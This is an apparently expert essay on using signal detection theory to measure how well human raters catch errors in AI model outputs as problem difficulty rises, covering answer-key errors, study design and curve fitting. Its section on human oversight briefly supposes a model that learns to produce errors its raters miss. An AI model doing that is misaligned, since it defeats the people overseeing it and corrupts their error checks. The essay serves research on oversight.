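The remedy is to convert each result to d′ before comparing, using hits and false alarms where the study reports them. If it reports only percent correct, and assuming no bias is reasonable, d′ is 2z(p) for single outputs and √2·z(p) for pairs. A table in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) applies the first formula and gives 1.05 for 70% correct. For pairs, 70% correct gives 0.74. A reader should also check whether a paired study has already divided by √2, as the face-image study did. Without that division, its d′ is 1.41 times too large to compare with one from single outputs.

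The pair formula assumes that the evidence from the two outputs is independent, which isn't true if the study makes the flawed output by copying a sound solution and altering a line. Odd notation that makes a rater suspicious of one copy also appears in the other, so it doesn't affect her choice. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, a rater with a d′ of 1 picks correctly 84% of the time, compared with 76% if the evidence were independent. She can also look for the line that differs. Pairs of this kind therefore make detection look easier than it would be for someone who sees only one version.

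### Planted errors and the model's own

An experimenter can plant errors in sound solutions or collect errors that models made themselves. Planted errors have a known location and a size that the experimenter controls, but they may be unlike real ones. If an experimenter changes a sign on line four and leaves the rest alone, line five no longer follows, and a careful reader can notice the break without understanding the mathematics. A model that makes the same mistake usually carries it through, so the later lines are consistent with it.

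A model's own errors are the ones raters will face, but they are harder to collect. If a model gets 2% of easy problems wrong, finding 50 errors means checking 2,500 solutions. On hard problems, correct solutions are scarce instead. The errors on easy problems may also be unusual, because they come from problems the model got wrong for some special reason. The kind of error can therefore change along with difficulty, and a drop in detection could come from either.

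Planted errors are better for measuring how detection depends on difficulty with everything else held constant, while the model's own errors are better for measuring how many get past the rater. A study that includes both at the same difficulty levels can compare the two curves. If the curves have similar thresholds and steepness, the cheaper planted errors can replace the model's own. If they differ, the results for the model's own errors are the ones that apply to real use.

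### When the answer key is wrong

Both approaches assume that somebody knows which outputs are flawed, which is doubtful for the hardest material. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research institute Epoch AI, was made with more care than most. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called these errors "small but critical".

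According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed 5 of the 300 problems in the three lower tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 of the 50 in the hardest tier. So 43% of the easier problems and 38% of the hardest had errors, and these figures don't show errors becoming more common with difficulty. But Epoch AI removed 14% of the hardest problems and under 2% of the rest, possibly because very hard problems are harder to repair. Publishing a problem also doesn't ensure that its errors are caught. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the benchmark's first published example problem made no sense as stated, and apparently nobody had reported it before. The problem's author confirmed the mistake.

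The models' rankings barely changed after the correction, but their scores rose, as expected if the old key had been marking correct answers wrong. In a study of raters, a faulty key also lowers scores and can distort the shape of the curve. Suppose a rater has an 84% hit rate and a 16% false-alarm rate, which gives a d′ of 2. The key is perfect for easy problems, but at the hardest level it mislabels 20% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones. Her measured hit rate there is 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 16%, or 70%, and her measured false-alarm rate is 30%. Her d′ appears to have fallen to 1.07 even though her ability is unchanged. A perfect rater would score only 1.68 against that key. When the key's error rate rises with difficulty, measured d′ therefore falls just as it would if the raters were getting worse at detecting errors.

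**Formal proof.** A computer can check a proof line by line if it is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems that relies on this. The check is sound only if the problem has been translated correctly. AI translated 18 of the 68 statements, and Epoch AI warns that errors may remain in them. Formalising a proof can also take an enormous amount of work. One 18-page proof became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised. The lack of a formal proof doesn't show that the ideas behind an attempt were wrong. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, produced verified results for 2 of the 68 problems in the benchmark run, and its other attempts ran out of budget. Raters also read ordinary prose, which can contain a bad argument for a theorem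 that Lean has confirmed.

**Executable tests.** Running a program against tests takes little effort and involves no human judgement about the answer. But tests only cover the inputs somebody thought of, so a flawed program may still pass, and a wrong test rejects good programs. FrontierMath already had automatic grading, since models submit their answers as code. The grader compares each submission with the key, so automatic grading didn't help when the key was wrong.

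**Planted errors** ensure that the altered solution is wrong, but the unaltered one must still be right. If a fifth of the supposedly sound solutions at the hardest level contain mistakes, some of the rater's apparent false alarms will be correct detections. Planting works best on independently verified solutions, such as prose versions of formal proofs.

**Statistical models of faulty labels** estimate the true labels and each judge's error rates from how often judges agree. The standard version assumes that judges err independently given the true label. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested this assumption on language models that judged the same answers ten times each. On the half of the material with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten judgements were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent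 ones. The standard model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the value calculated from human labels in none of 42 settings. Adding a parameter for the correlation between judgements raised this coverage to 90% on the balanced material.

People who check the same proof are probably less alike than ten runs of one model, but they can miss the same error, and then their agreement looks like evidence that the proof is sound. Zhang and Martinez also found that their method recovered the truth well only where the judge accepted right answers much more often than wrong ones. For a rater, this difference is her hit rate minus her false-alarm rate, and it shrinks as the material gets harder. Where the difference was small, adding some known labels improved the estimate of how many answers were right but didn't help identify which ones. Statistical correction therefore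 works least well on the hardest material, where the key is most likely to contain errors.

Tests and formal proofs are the best basis for the answer key where they exist. Otherwise, two experts can write the key independently, and the study can report how often they disagree at each difficulty level.

### Sound outputs at every level

Early psychophysicists used trials without a stimulus to catch observers who reported things that weren't there. According to Appalachian State University's *Theory of Signal Detectability*, they hoped to train observers out of their biases, but later realized that bias was probably unavoidable and had to be measured. A rater's false-alarm rate may also change with difficulty. Suppose a rater flags 70% of flawed solutions at every level, so her error detection seems unaffected by difficulty. If she flags 10% of sound solutions to easy problems but 60% of sound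 solutions to hard ones, because hard mathematics looks suspicious to her, her d′ falls from 1.81 to 0.27. A study that took its sound solutions only from easy problems would wrongly give her a d′ of 1.81 at every level.

The sound outputs should come from the same models as the flawed ones and be about the same length, or raters may learn to flag whatever is long or badly formatted. The share of flawed outputs should be the same at each difficulty level, since raters tend to flag less readily when errors are rare.

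Mixing the difficulty levels in random order is usually better than presenting them in blocks. Even where mixing doesn't hold the rater to a single criterion, it separates the effect of difficulty from that of fatigue. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes rather than because they become less able to see the faults. If the hardest block always came last, the same change would look like an effect of difficulty. Blocks make sense when the study is meant to copy a workplace where some people receive only hard cases, and then different raters should get the blocks in different orders.

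### A specification

A sound study of how detection falls with difficulty would look roughly like this:

- The problems have difficulties on an outside scale, such as the logarithm of expert solving time, fixed before any rater sees them.
- At every level, half the outputs are flawed and half are sound, from the same models and of similar length. Most of the errors are the models' own, with some planted errors at each level for comparison.
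- The rater flags or passes one output at a time and gives a confidence rating. If she flags it, she names the most suspicious passage and then a second choice.
- The key comes from tests, formal proofs or two independent experts, never from the raters. The report gives the estimated error rate of the key at each level.
- Each rater gets the levels mixed in her own random order and sees each problem only once, so that she can't compare a flawed version with a sound one.
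- The published data include the counts of hits and false alarms for each rater at each level, so that others can calculate d′ themselves.

Medical imaging studies give a sense of how many raters and items a study needs. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of clinicians looking for fractures, planned for 18 readers and 500 X-rays, half of them normal. Its power calculation gave an 85% chance of detecting a 10% difference in accuracy. At eight minutes per solution, a rater would need 67 hours to check 500 model solutions, so most studies of model outputs will have to give each rater a subset, with enough overlap between subsets to put all the raters on one scale.

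## Separating the ability to see errors from the readiness to report them

Suppose a rater catches 84% of the errors in solutions to undergraduate problems and 50% of the errors in solutions to graduate problems. She also flags 16% of the sound undergraduate solutions. If she flags 16% of the sound graduate solutions too, her d′ falls from 2 to 1, so she is worse at telling flawed work from sound on the graduate problems. If she flags only 2.3% of them, her d′ is still 2, so she sees the errors equally well at both levels but needs more evidence before she reports one in graduate work.

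Since z(0.84) is 1, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.16) is −1 and z(0.023) is −2, d′ on undergraduate work is 1 − (−1) = 2. On graduate work, d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1 if the false-alarm rate is 0.16, or 0 − (−2) = 2 if it is 0.023.

Caution is easier to fix than a drop in d′. If the cautious rater reports weaker suspicions until her false-alarm rate returns to 16%, she will again catch 84% of the errors. A rater whose d′ has fallen to 1 can also get back to 84%, but only by flagging half of the sound solutions.

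An observer's c can rise because she has become more cautious or because her d′ has fallen, since c is measured from a midpoint that moves with d′. If she starts with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0, her cut-off k is 1. If d′ then falls to 1 and k stays the same, c rises to 0.5. If d′ stays at 2 and she becomes cautious enough to move k to 2, c rises to 1. Because k, which is −z(F), changes only in the second case, it is the clearer number to plot beside d′ at each level of difficulty.

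With several raters, d′ and k should be estimated separately for each one. If two raters both have a d′ of 2, but one has k = 0 and the other k = 2, on average they catch 74% of the errors and flag 26% of the sound outputs. Those pooled rates give a d′ of only 1.28. If raters differ more in how cautious they are on hard material, pooled d′ will fall with difficulty even if no rater's sensitivity changes.

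### How the criterion moves the curve

A flawed solution of difficulty x gives the rater evidence with mean d′(x) and a standard deviation of 1, and she flags the solution if the evidence exceeds k. Her hit rate is therefore

H(x) = Φ(d′(x) − k)

Suppose her sensitivity falls in a straight line, by s standard deviations per unit of difficulty, so that d′(x) = m − sx. Then

H(x) = Φ(m − k − sx) = Φ(−s(x − α)), where α = (m − k)/s

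The cut-off appears only in α, the difficulty at which she catches half the errors. Raising k by one standard deviation slides the curve 1/s units towards easier material and leaves its shape alone. The steepness depends only on s, the rate at which sensitivity falls. (A logistic curve with β = 1.7s is nearly identical to this one.) With m = 4 and s = 0.5, the curve looks like this at two cut-offs:

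| Difficulty | d′ | Hits if F = 16% (k = 1) | Hits if F = 2.3% (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 99% | 93% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 98% | 84% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 93% | 69% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 84% | 50% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 6 | 1.0 | 50% | 16% |
| 7 | 0.5 | 31% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.0 | 16% | 2% |

The cautious curve (k = 2) is the k = 1 curve moved two levels to the left. The table also contains both versions of the opening example, in which the hit rate falls from 84% to 50% either because d′ halves between levels 4 and 6 while k stays at 1, or because k rises from 1 to 2 at level 4.

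The curves do not slide beyond level 8, where d′ is zero. Each stays at its floor, which is lower for the cautious rater.

*Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods* reports an experiment that fits this derivation. Observers judged whether the middle one of three blobs sat above or below the line through the outer two. When unsure, they guessed in one condition and always answered "up" in the other. This change shifted the psychometric function sideways, and a single slope fitted both conditions about as well as separate slopes. The shift also appeared at large offsets, where observers were rarely unsure.

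However, a sideways shift does not prove that the criterion has moved, because a rise in k and an equal drop in m produce the same hit rates in the formula. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* describes two experiments in which adapting people to happy or sad stimuli shifted their curves, and changes in perception accounted for more of the shift than changes in decision rules. With raters, the false-alarm rate can distinguish a change in k from a change in m, because it depends on k and not on m.

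The threshold also depends on sensitivity, so two equally cautious observers can have different thresholds if one is less sensitive. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked language models whether using a given tool was wise, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and scored how strongly the facts favoured it. The score at which a model's fitted curve crossed 50% correlated almost perfectly with the criterion c divided by the sensitivity d′ (r = 0.999). Both numbers come from the same answers, so the correlation checks the algebra but is not independent evidence.

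If sensitivity doesn't fall in a straight line, the criterion also affects the measured steepness. Suppose d′ halves with each level of difficulty, from 4 to 2 to 1 to 0.5. A rater with k = 1 catches half the errors at the level where d′ is 1 and falling at a rate of 0.69 per level. A rater with k = 2 catches half the errors one level earlier, where d′ is 2 and falling at a rate of 1.39 per level. Her curve is twice as steep at its halfway point, so her detection would seem to drop more suddenly, although both raters see errors equally well at every level.

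### ROC curves and unequal spreads

For a d′ of 2, moving the cut-off traces an ROC curve on which false-alarm rates of 2.3%, 16% and 50% correspond to hit rates of 50%, 84% and 98%. For a d′ of 1, the hit rates at the same false-alarm rates are 16%, 50% and 84%. The undergraduate results and the cautious version of the graduate results lie on one curve, and the other version of the graduate results lies on a lower one.

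The area under the curve is the chance that a random flawed output gives the rater more evidence of error than a random sound one, so it is also her expected accuracy in a paired design. It is 92% for a d′ of 2 and 76% for a d′ of 1, and d′ equals √2·z(area). *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this conversion for language models that judged whether texts were written by AI. The experimenters also told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. If signal detection theory describes the judgements, changing the stated percentage should move the criterion but not change the area. The same check would be easy to run on human raters.

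When the evidence from flawed outputs varies more than the evidence from sound ones, the ROC curve is lopsided. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line whose slope, r, is the standard deviation for sound outputs divided by the one for flawed outputs. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, gives a slope of about 0.80 as typical of human recognition memory, which means the evidence from remembered items varies about 1.25 times as much as the evidence from new ones. Cacioli found slopes as low as 0.52 for language models answering trivia questions.

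The measure that allows for this is

d_a = √(2/(1 + r²)) × (z(H) − r·z(F))

(Cacioli prints the formula with the ratio multiplying z(H), which is correct only if the ratio is inverted.) In the earlier confidence-rating example, d′ fell from 1.26 to 0.97 as the cut-off loosened. With r = 0.8, d_a stays between 1.10 and 1.13 for all four cut-offs. If a rater's cut-off drifts with difficulty, d′ can therefore change by about a quarter even though her ability has not changed.

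### Rates of 0 and 1

Unlike the half-trial adjustment described earlier, which changes only rates of 0 and 1, the log-linear correction replaces every rate with (count + 0.5)/(N + 1). So 25 out of 25 becomes 25.5/26, or 98.1%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies this correction to people's judgments of whether their teammates were AI or human.

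Both corrections cap the measured d′ at a value that depends on the number of trials. With the log-linear correction, a perfect rater gets a d′ of 4.1 on 25 flawed and 25 sound outputs, and 5.8 on 250 of each. Suppose a rater's true d′ falls steadily from 7 at the easiest level to 1 at the seventh. With 25 outputs of each kind per level, the measured d′ would stay near 4 for the first few levels and then start to drop. The small number of trials causes this plateau, though the pattern looks like a sudden loss of ability. When raters are nearly perfect at a level, the results show only that d′ is too high to measure precisely with that many trials.

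"Not sure" answers can distort d′ as well. The study of AI teammates left these answers out when calculating d′. If raters say "not sure" more often on hard material, leaving those answers out removes the judgements most likely to be wrong, so sensitivity seems to fall less with difficulty than it does.

### Continuous or all-or-none evidence

Signal detection theory assumes that suspicion comes in degrees. On the all-or-none account, a rater either sees the error, with probability p, or sees nothing and guesses, flagging at some rate g. In the simplest version she never "sees" an error in a sound output, so F = g and

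H = p + (1 − p)g

As g goes from 0 to 1, the ROC runs in a straight line from the point with no false alarms and a hit rate of p to the top right corner. Signal detection theory instead predicts a curve that starts at the bottom left corner and bows upwards.

Rearranging the formula gives p = (H − F)/(1 − F). In the opening example, p is 81% for the undergraduate solutions. For the graduate solutions, it is 40% if the rater flags 16% of the sound ones and 49% if she flags 2.3%. On the all-or-none account, she is therefore much less able to see errors in the graduate solutions in both cases, while d′ is lower only in the first.

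Changing her criterion on the undergraduate solutions would help determine whether the evidence is all-or-none or continuous. Suppose she becomes stricter until she flags only 2.3% of the sound ones. If the evidence is all-or-none, she loses only some lucky guesses and her hit rate falls from 84% to 81%. If the evidence is continuous, her hit rate falls to 50%.

Experiments on detecting faint lights and tones have mostly produced curved ROCs, a main reason signal detection theory displaced the older threshold theory. In recognition memory, ROCs from confidence ratings are also usually curved, but defenders of all-or-none models reply that using ratings can bend an ROC that would otherwise be straight. If people who clearly remember an item sometimes choose the second-highest rating instead of the highest, the strictest point on the ROC drops below the straight line. A fairer test uses yes-or-no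 answers and moves the criterion by changing the share of old items or the rewards for each answer. Such tests of memory have given conflicting results, with some ROCs close to straight and others clearly curved.

Judgements about errors could be all-or-none or graded. Someone who knows a theorem may see at once that a proof misuses it, while someone who doesn't know it may see nothing wrong. A slip in a long calculation is more likely to leave a vague sense that the answer is too large. A test that mixes both types of error would give an ROC that starts well above the bottom left corner and then curves. Dong and colleagues found nearly all-or-none behaviour in language models, whose answers depended on whether the evidence favoured an action but hardly at all on how strongly. A step function predicted their answers to new questions as well as a logistic curve did. Confidence ratings at every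 level of difficulty would show which shape human raters produce, though the objection about ratings applies to them too.

### A published case: an inspection aid that gets worse

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, fitted psychometric functions to data from an experiment on noticing that an automated aid has become less reliable. Sixty people looked for scratches on smartphone screens, each working with two aids, one right 75% of the time and the other 90%. After a training phase, the aid's reliability stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Over the next 100 trials, people pressed a button if they thought the aid had got worse.

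Here the signal is a drop in reliability, so reporting a drop that didn't happen is a false alarm. Tan and colleagues define the threshold as the drop that half of the participants would report. After 100 trials, the threshold was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid, which suggests that people were worse at noticing drops in the more reliable aid.

Their fitted curves say otherwise. The log-odds of a report are −0.788 + 0.312 × drop for the 75% aid and −2.359 + 0.514 × drop for the 90% aid. Converting these to probabilities, and then to d′ and k, gives:

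| | 75% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with no drop (false alarms) | 31% | 9% |
| Reports of a 5-point drop | 68% | 55% |
| Reports of a 10-point drop | 91% | 94% |
| Threshold | 2.5 points | 4.6 points |
| d′ for a 5-point drop | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| d′ for a 10-point drop | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Cut-off k | 0.5 | 1.4 |

People distinguished a real drop from none considerably better with the 90% aid, even though its threshold was higher. The threshold for the 75% aid is low because people reported a decline 31% of the time when there was none, so a small drop was enough to raise that rate to 50%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a reliable aid makes people more conservative about reporting, and the values of k support this. But d′ was also higher with the 90% aid, by 0.5 for a 5-point drop and by 1.1 for a 10-point drop, which the threshold does not show.

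The difference in d′ probably comes more from the task than from the people. An aid that is right 75% of the time makes about 25 errors in 100 trials, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so ten extra errors are 2.3 standard deviations above the average. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes about 10 errors, with a standard deviation of 3, so ten extra errors are 3.3 standard deviations above the average.

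These figures describe a typical participant, because the model gives each person their own baseline and those baselines varied a lot. Averaging over people would lower d′ for a 10-point drop to roughly 1.3 and 2.0, in the same order. The analysis also includes only three drop sizes, so the shape of the curve between them depends on the logistic assumption.

Tan and colleagues also report that thresholds fell with time. For the 75% aid, the threshold after 20 trials was 18 points, well beyond the largest drop they tested. Between 20 and 100 trials, d′ for a 10-point drop rose from 1.0 to 1.8 and k fell from 2.1 to 0.5. So people accumulated more evidence, but they also had more chances to press the button, whether or not the aid had changed.

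### What moves the criterion

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first found this when they cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Targets are also rare in many real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America.

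When targets become rare, most of the change is in the criterion. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people found 58% of targets when half the displays had one and 40% when a tenth did, while false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. From those averages, d′ barely changes, from 2.3 to 2.4, while the criterion k rises from 2.1 to 2.7. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made the criterion more conservative by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while sensitivity changed by 0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero. Smaller studies reported larger criterion shifts, which may reflect publication bias. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. *Influence of being videotaped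 on the prevalence effect during visual search* found slightly lower sensitivity for rare targets, but the drop was very small compared with the shift in criterion.

The shift was larger when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite and apply a category more loosely as its members become rare. Raters of model outputs often get no feedback, so the shift may be smaller for them than in the laboratory.

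Model errors are usually rarer on easy problems than on hard ones, and this can hide a loss of sensitivity. A rater who wants to be right as often as possible should flag an output when it is more likely to be flawed than sound. If a share q of outputs is flawed and the two spreads are equal, her best criterion is c = ln((1 − q)/q)/d′. On easy problems with 2% flawed outputs and a d′ of 3, c is 1.3 and she catches 58% of the errors. On hard problems where half the outputs are flawed and d′ is 2, c is 0 and she catches 84%. Her hit rate rises with difficulty even though her sensitivity falls. A study with equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs at every level would not reproduce this rise, and its hit rates would not predict those of a workplace.

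Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other, and a checklist showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were about 0.3 points (22%) further from the correct one if they had been told the original mark came from AI. When the mark was too high, its stated source made no significant difference.

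Because every mark was wrong, the experiment has no false-alarm rate and can't separate sensitivity from the criterion. The checklist made the right mark easy to work out, so a change in willingness to overrule seems more likely than a change in ability to see the error. Including some work that deserved a 5 would have made it possible to measure the two separately. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but this is doubtful because teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions.

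Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Recommendations lowered the criterion by 0.19 to 0.34, so people needed less evidence to say the theme was there. Neither d′ nor accuracy differed significantly. People with more knowledge of the task had higher d′, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but supporting that conclusion would require testing whether recommendations shifted both groups equally. Each person also did only 10 test trials, so the individual estimates are noisy.

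Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied language models that check other models' restaurant recommendations. The checkers caught almost every planted error, however long the accompanying account of how the recommendation was reached, but longer accounts made some checkers reject more correct recommendations. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 58% to 96%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in criterion. However, a hit rate close to 100% can't rise much further, so the same results could occur if a checker became worse at telling good recommendations from bad.

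A detection curve is simplest to interpret if the rater keeps the same cut-off at every level of difficulty. Research on memory suggests that people often do. In a 1998 experiment, Vincent Stretch and John Wixted used colour to signal which test words came from a well-studied set and which from a poorly studied one. People could have demanded a stronger memory before saying "old" to words in the well-studied colour, but they falsely recognised new words about equally often in both colours. Raters may behave differently, since they can usually tell that a proof is hard. Tan's participants used different cut-offs for the two aids, but they had a training phase with each aid and didn't have to change cut-offs from one trial to the next.

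A rater who adjusted her criterion perfectly would not have a stable curve. With 10% of outputs flawed at every level and d′ falling from 3 to 2 to 1, the criterion that makes her right most often gives hit rates of 78%, 46% and 4%. If she kept the criterion that was best at the first level, she would catch 78%, 41% and 11%. As flaws become harder to see, she should rely more on the fact that most outputs are sound, until she flags almost nothing. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports a similar result, that accepting more AI advice improves people's performance when the AI is more accurate than they are and can hurt it when the AI is less accurate. As models overtake their raters, sensible deference could therefore make hit rates fall towards zero before sensitivity does.

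### Signal detection in human oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for the human oversight that laws increasingly require of high-risk AI systems. They argue that oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that different features of the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity and response bias. For example, a more informative display might raise sensitivity, while a warning about the cost of misses might change only the bias. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* applies the theory to people checking information that an AI extracted from documents. In its two online experiments, both what people learned beforehand and the design of the display changed how well they found errors.

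Langer and colleagues extend the framework to unfair outputs, which requires first choosing a standard of fairness. If two reasonable standards disagree about a tenth of the decisions, a rater who follows one perfectly will appear to make errors when scored by the other, and the disagreement will lower her measured d′.

The theory could also describe people who judge debates between AI models. An experimenter would ask the judge to rate each claim as true or misleading and say how sure she is, so that each claim counts as a trial. Her d′ measures how well she tells misleading claims from true ones. Meta-d′ measures how well her confidence separates her right judgements from her wrong ones, in the same units as d′. If meta-d′ is much lower than d′, she can tell the claims apart but doesn't know when to trust herself. These ratings might reveal which arguments fool a judge, which a single verdict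 per debate can't do. But claims in one debate depend on each other, someone needs to know whether each one is true, and a debater can mislead with true claims.

The most basic objection to these proposals is that detection is only part of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists error detection as one of three ways oversight can reduce harm. The others are taking over when the system fails, and combining human and AI judgement so that the pair outperforms either alone. The paper adds that detecting errors only helps if the overseer can also intervene effectively.

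A second objection is that d′ depends on the particular set of errors as well as the rater. Experimenters can all use the same faint flash, but the errors that raters see change from model to model. A newer model may make fewer blatant errors, which lowers d′ even if the raters are as good as ever. A model that had learned to produce errors its raters don't notice would lower d′ further. The measurements therefore need repeating for each new model.

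Sensitivity and criterion may not be independent when outputs are long. Caruso and colleagues describe an account of visual search by Wolfe and colleagues in which the searcher has two thresholds, one for how much evidence she needs to call something a target and one for how long she searches before giving up. A rater who expects few errors may skim a 20-page proof and stop early. She then has less evidence to judge, so her expectation lowers her sensitivity as well as raising her cut-off. Recording how long raters spend on each output would at least show whether d′ and reading time drop at the same level of difficulty.

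## Fitting the curve and testing for a sudden drop

With hits and false alarms counted at each level, the next step is to find the detection curve that agrees best with the counts. Suppose a rater checks 20 flawed outputs at each of five levels on a nine-point scale and never flags a sound one. Her invented results are:

| Difficulty | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 2 |

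### From counts to a curve

The usual fit treats every judgement as an independent toss of a coin that lands on "flag" with probability P(x). If the rater catches y of n errors at a level, the logarithm of the probability of that result is, apart from a constant,

y ln P(x) + (n − y) ln(1 − P(x))

The sum over all levels is the log-likelihood of the curve. At difficulty 3, a curve that predicts 70% scores 14 ln 0.7 + 6 ln 0.3 = −12.2, and a curve that predicts 50% scores −13.9. The gap of 1.6 means the 70% curve makes the result about five times as probable. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the parameters with the highest log-likelihood.

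Some parameters can be fixed rather than fitted. *Fitting the psychometric function* describes the convention of setting the lapse rate to zero or a small constant and the guess rate to chance performance, which is zero in a yes-or-no task. Some analysts also fix the slope, often without justification. A wrong fixed value can bias the remaining estimates. The guess rate γ is the rater's false-alarm rate, so the sound outputs can provide a better value than zero. If she flags two of 20 sound outputs, adding 2 ln γ + 18 ln(1 − γ) to the log-likelihood leaves γ free but keeps it near 10%.

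The rater in the example made no false alarms, so the floor can stay at 0, with the ceiling at 100%. The best logistic curve then has a threshold of 5.0, a steepness of 0.51 (a spread of 4.3 points), and a log-likelihood of −51.5.

A Bayesian fit multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each parameter value was before the data were collected. The result is a distribution over curves. Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) built a program that does this with default priors, described in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*. With fewer than 200 to 300 trials, the prior had too much influence, and the mean and median of the distribution often gave badly biased widths, so they report the single most probable curve instead.

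### Intervals and goodness of fit

Analysts usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around a fitted parameter. They simulate thousands of new data sets from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the estimates. A quicker approximation calculates the interval from how sharply the likelihood falls on either side of its peak. For the rater above, this approximation gives a threshold between 4.1 and 5.9 and a spread between 3.1 and 7.2 points. Her hundred judgements locate the middle of her decline fairly well but leave its speed uncertain by a factor of more than two.

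Intervals for real data should probably be wider. Schütt and colleagues cite several simulation studies in which bootstrap intervals came out too narrow. Judgements also vary more than coin tosses do, since attention drifts and one answer influences the next. Schütt and colleagues allow for this by letting the chance of success vary randomly between blocks of trials. If that variation has a relative size η, the variance of a block's score is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)η², where N is the number of trials in the block. At η = 0.2, about the highest they usually found in experienced observers, the score on a 100-trial block has about five times the variance the coin-toss model predicts.

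People also change between sessions. Rinderknecht, Lambercy and Gassert (2018), in *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*, had 33 people judge on five days which of two wrist movements was larger. Simulations of unchanging observers predicted a test-retest reliability of 0.77 for the threshold, but the measured value was 0.21. An interval estimated from one session is therefore a poor guide to the same rater's threshold a week later.

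A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the curve describes the data. The standard measure is the deviance, which is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the curve and a model that matches every level exactly. In the example the deviance is 0.34, while chance alone would give about 3 (five levels minus two fitted parameters), so the invented data fit more closely than expected. Wichmann and Hill remark that fits "too good to be true" appear in the literature more often than one would hope, and that informal removal of outliers can produce them. They recommend judging the deviance against simulated data, because χ² tables are unreliable for small experiments.

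A large deviance can mean that the curve has the wrong shape, that the judgements depend on one another, or that the rater learned or tired during the task. Schütt and colleagues consider it impractical to reject such data, because researchers often have no alternative to fitting a sigmoid, so their method widens the intervals instead. This is sensible for estimating a threshold but risky when testing for a sudden drop, because a real break in the curve would also make a smooth fit poor, and the method would treat it as noise.

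### The choice of S-shape

The logistic curve is convenient, and the cumulative normal follows from signal detection theory when sensitivity falls in a straight line. The Weibull function comes from a different idea. For a task that takes a skilled person t minutes, a falling version is

P(t) = exp(−ln 2 · (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the length at which the rater catches half the errors and b sets the steepness. With b = 1 it is the constant-risk curve described earlier. The table compares the three shapes when all have the same midpoint and a spread of 2.27 doublings of t.

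| Doublings from the midpoint | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 95% | 87% | 72% | 50% | 28% | 13% | 5% |
| Cumulative normal | 96% | 88% | 72% | 50% | 28% | 12% | 4% |
| Weibull, b = 1 | 92% | 84% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |

The choice between a logistic and a normal curve matters little, because a study would need about 800 flawed outputs to tell them apart at three doublings below the midpoint, all at that one difficulty. The Weibull curve differs more because it leaves the ceiling early and reaches the floor abruptly, so it looks like a gradual decline followed by a sudden drop.

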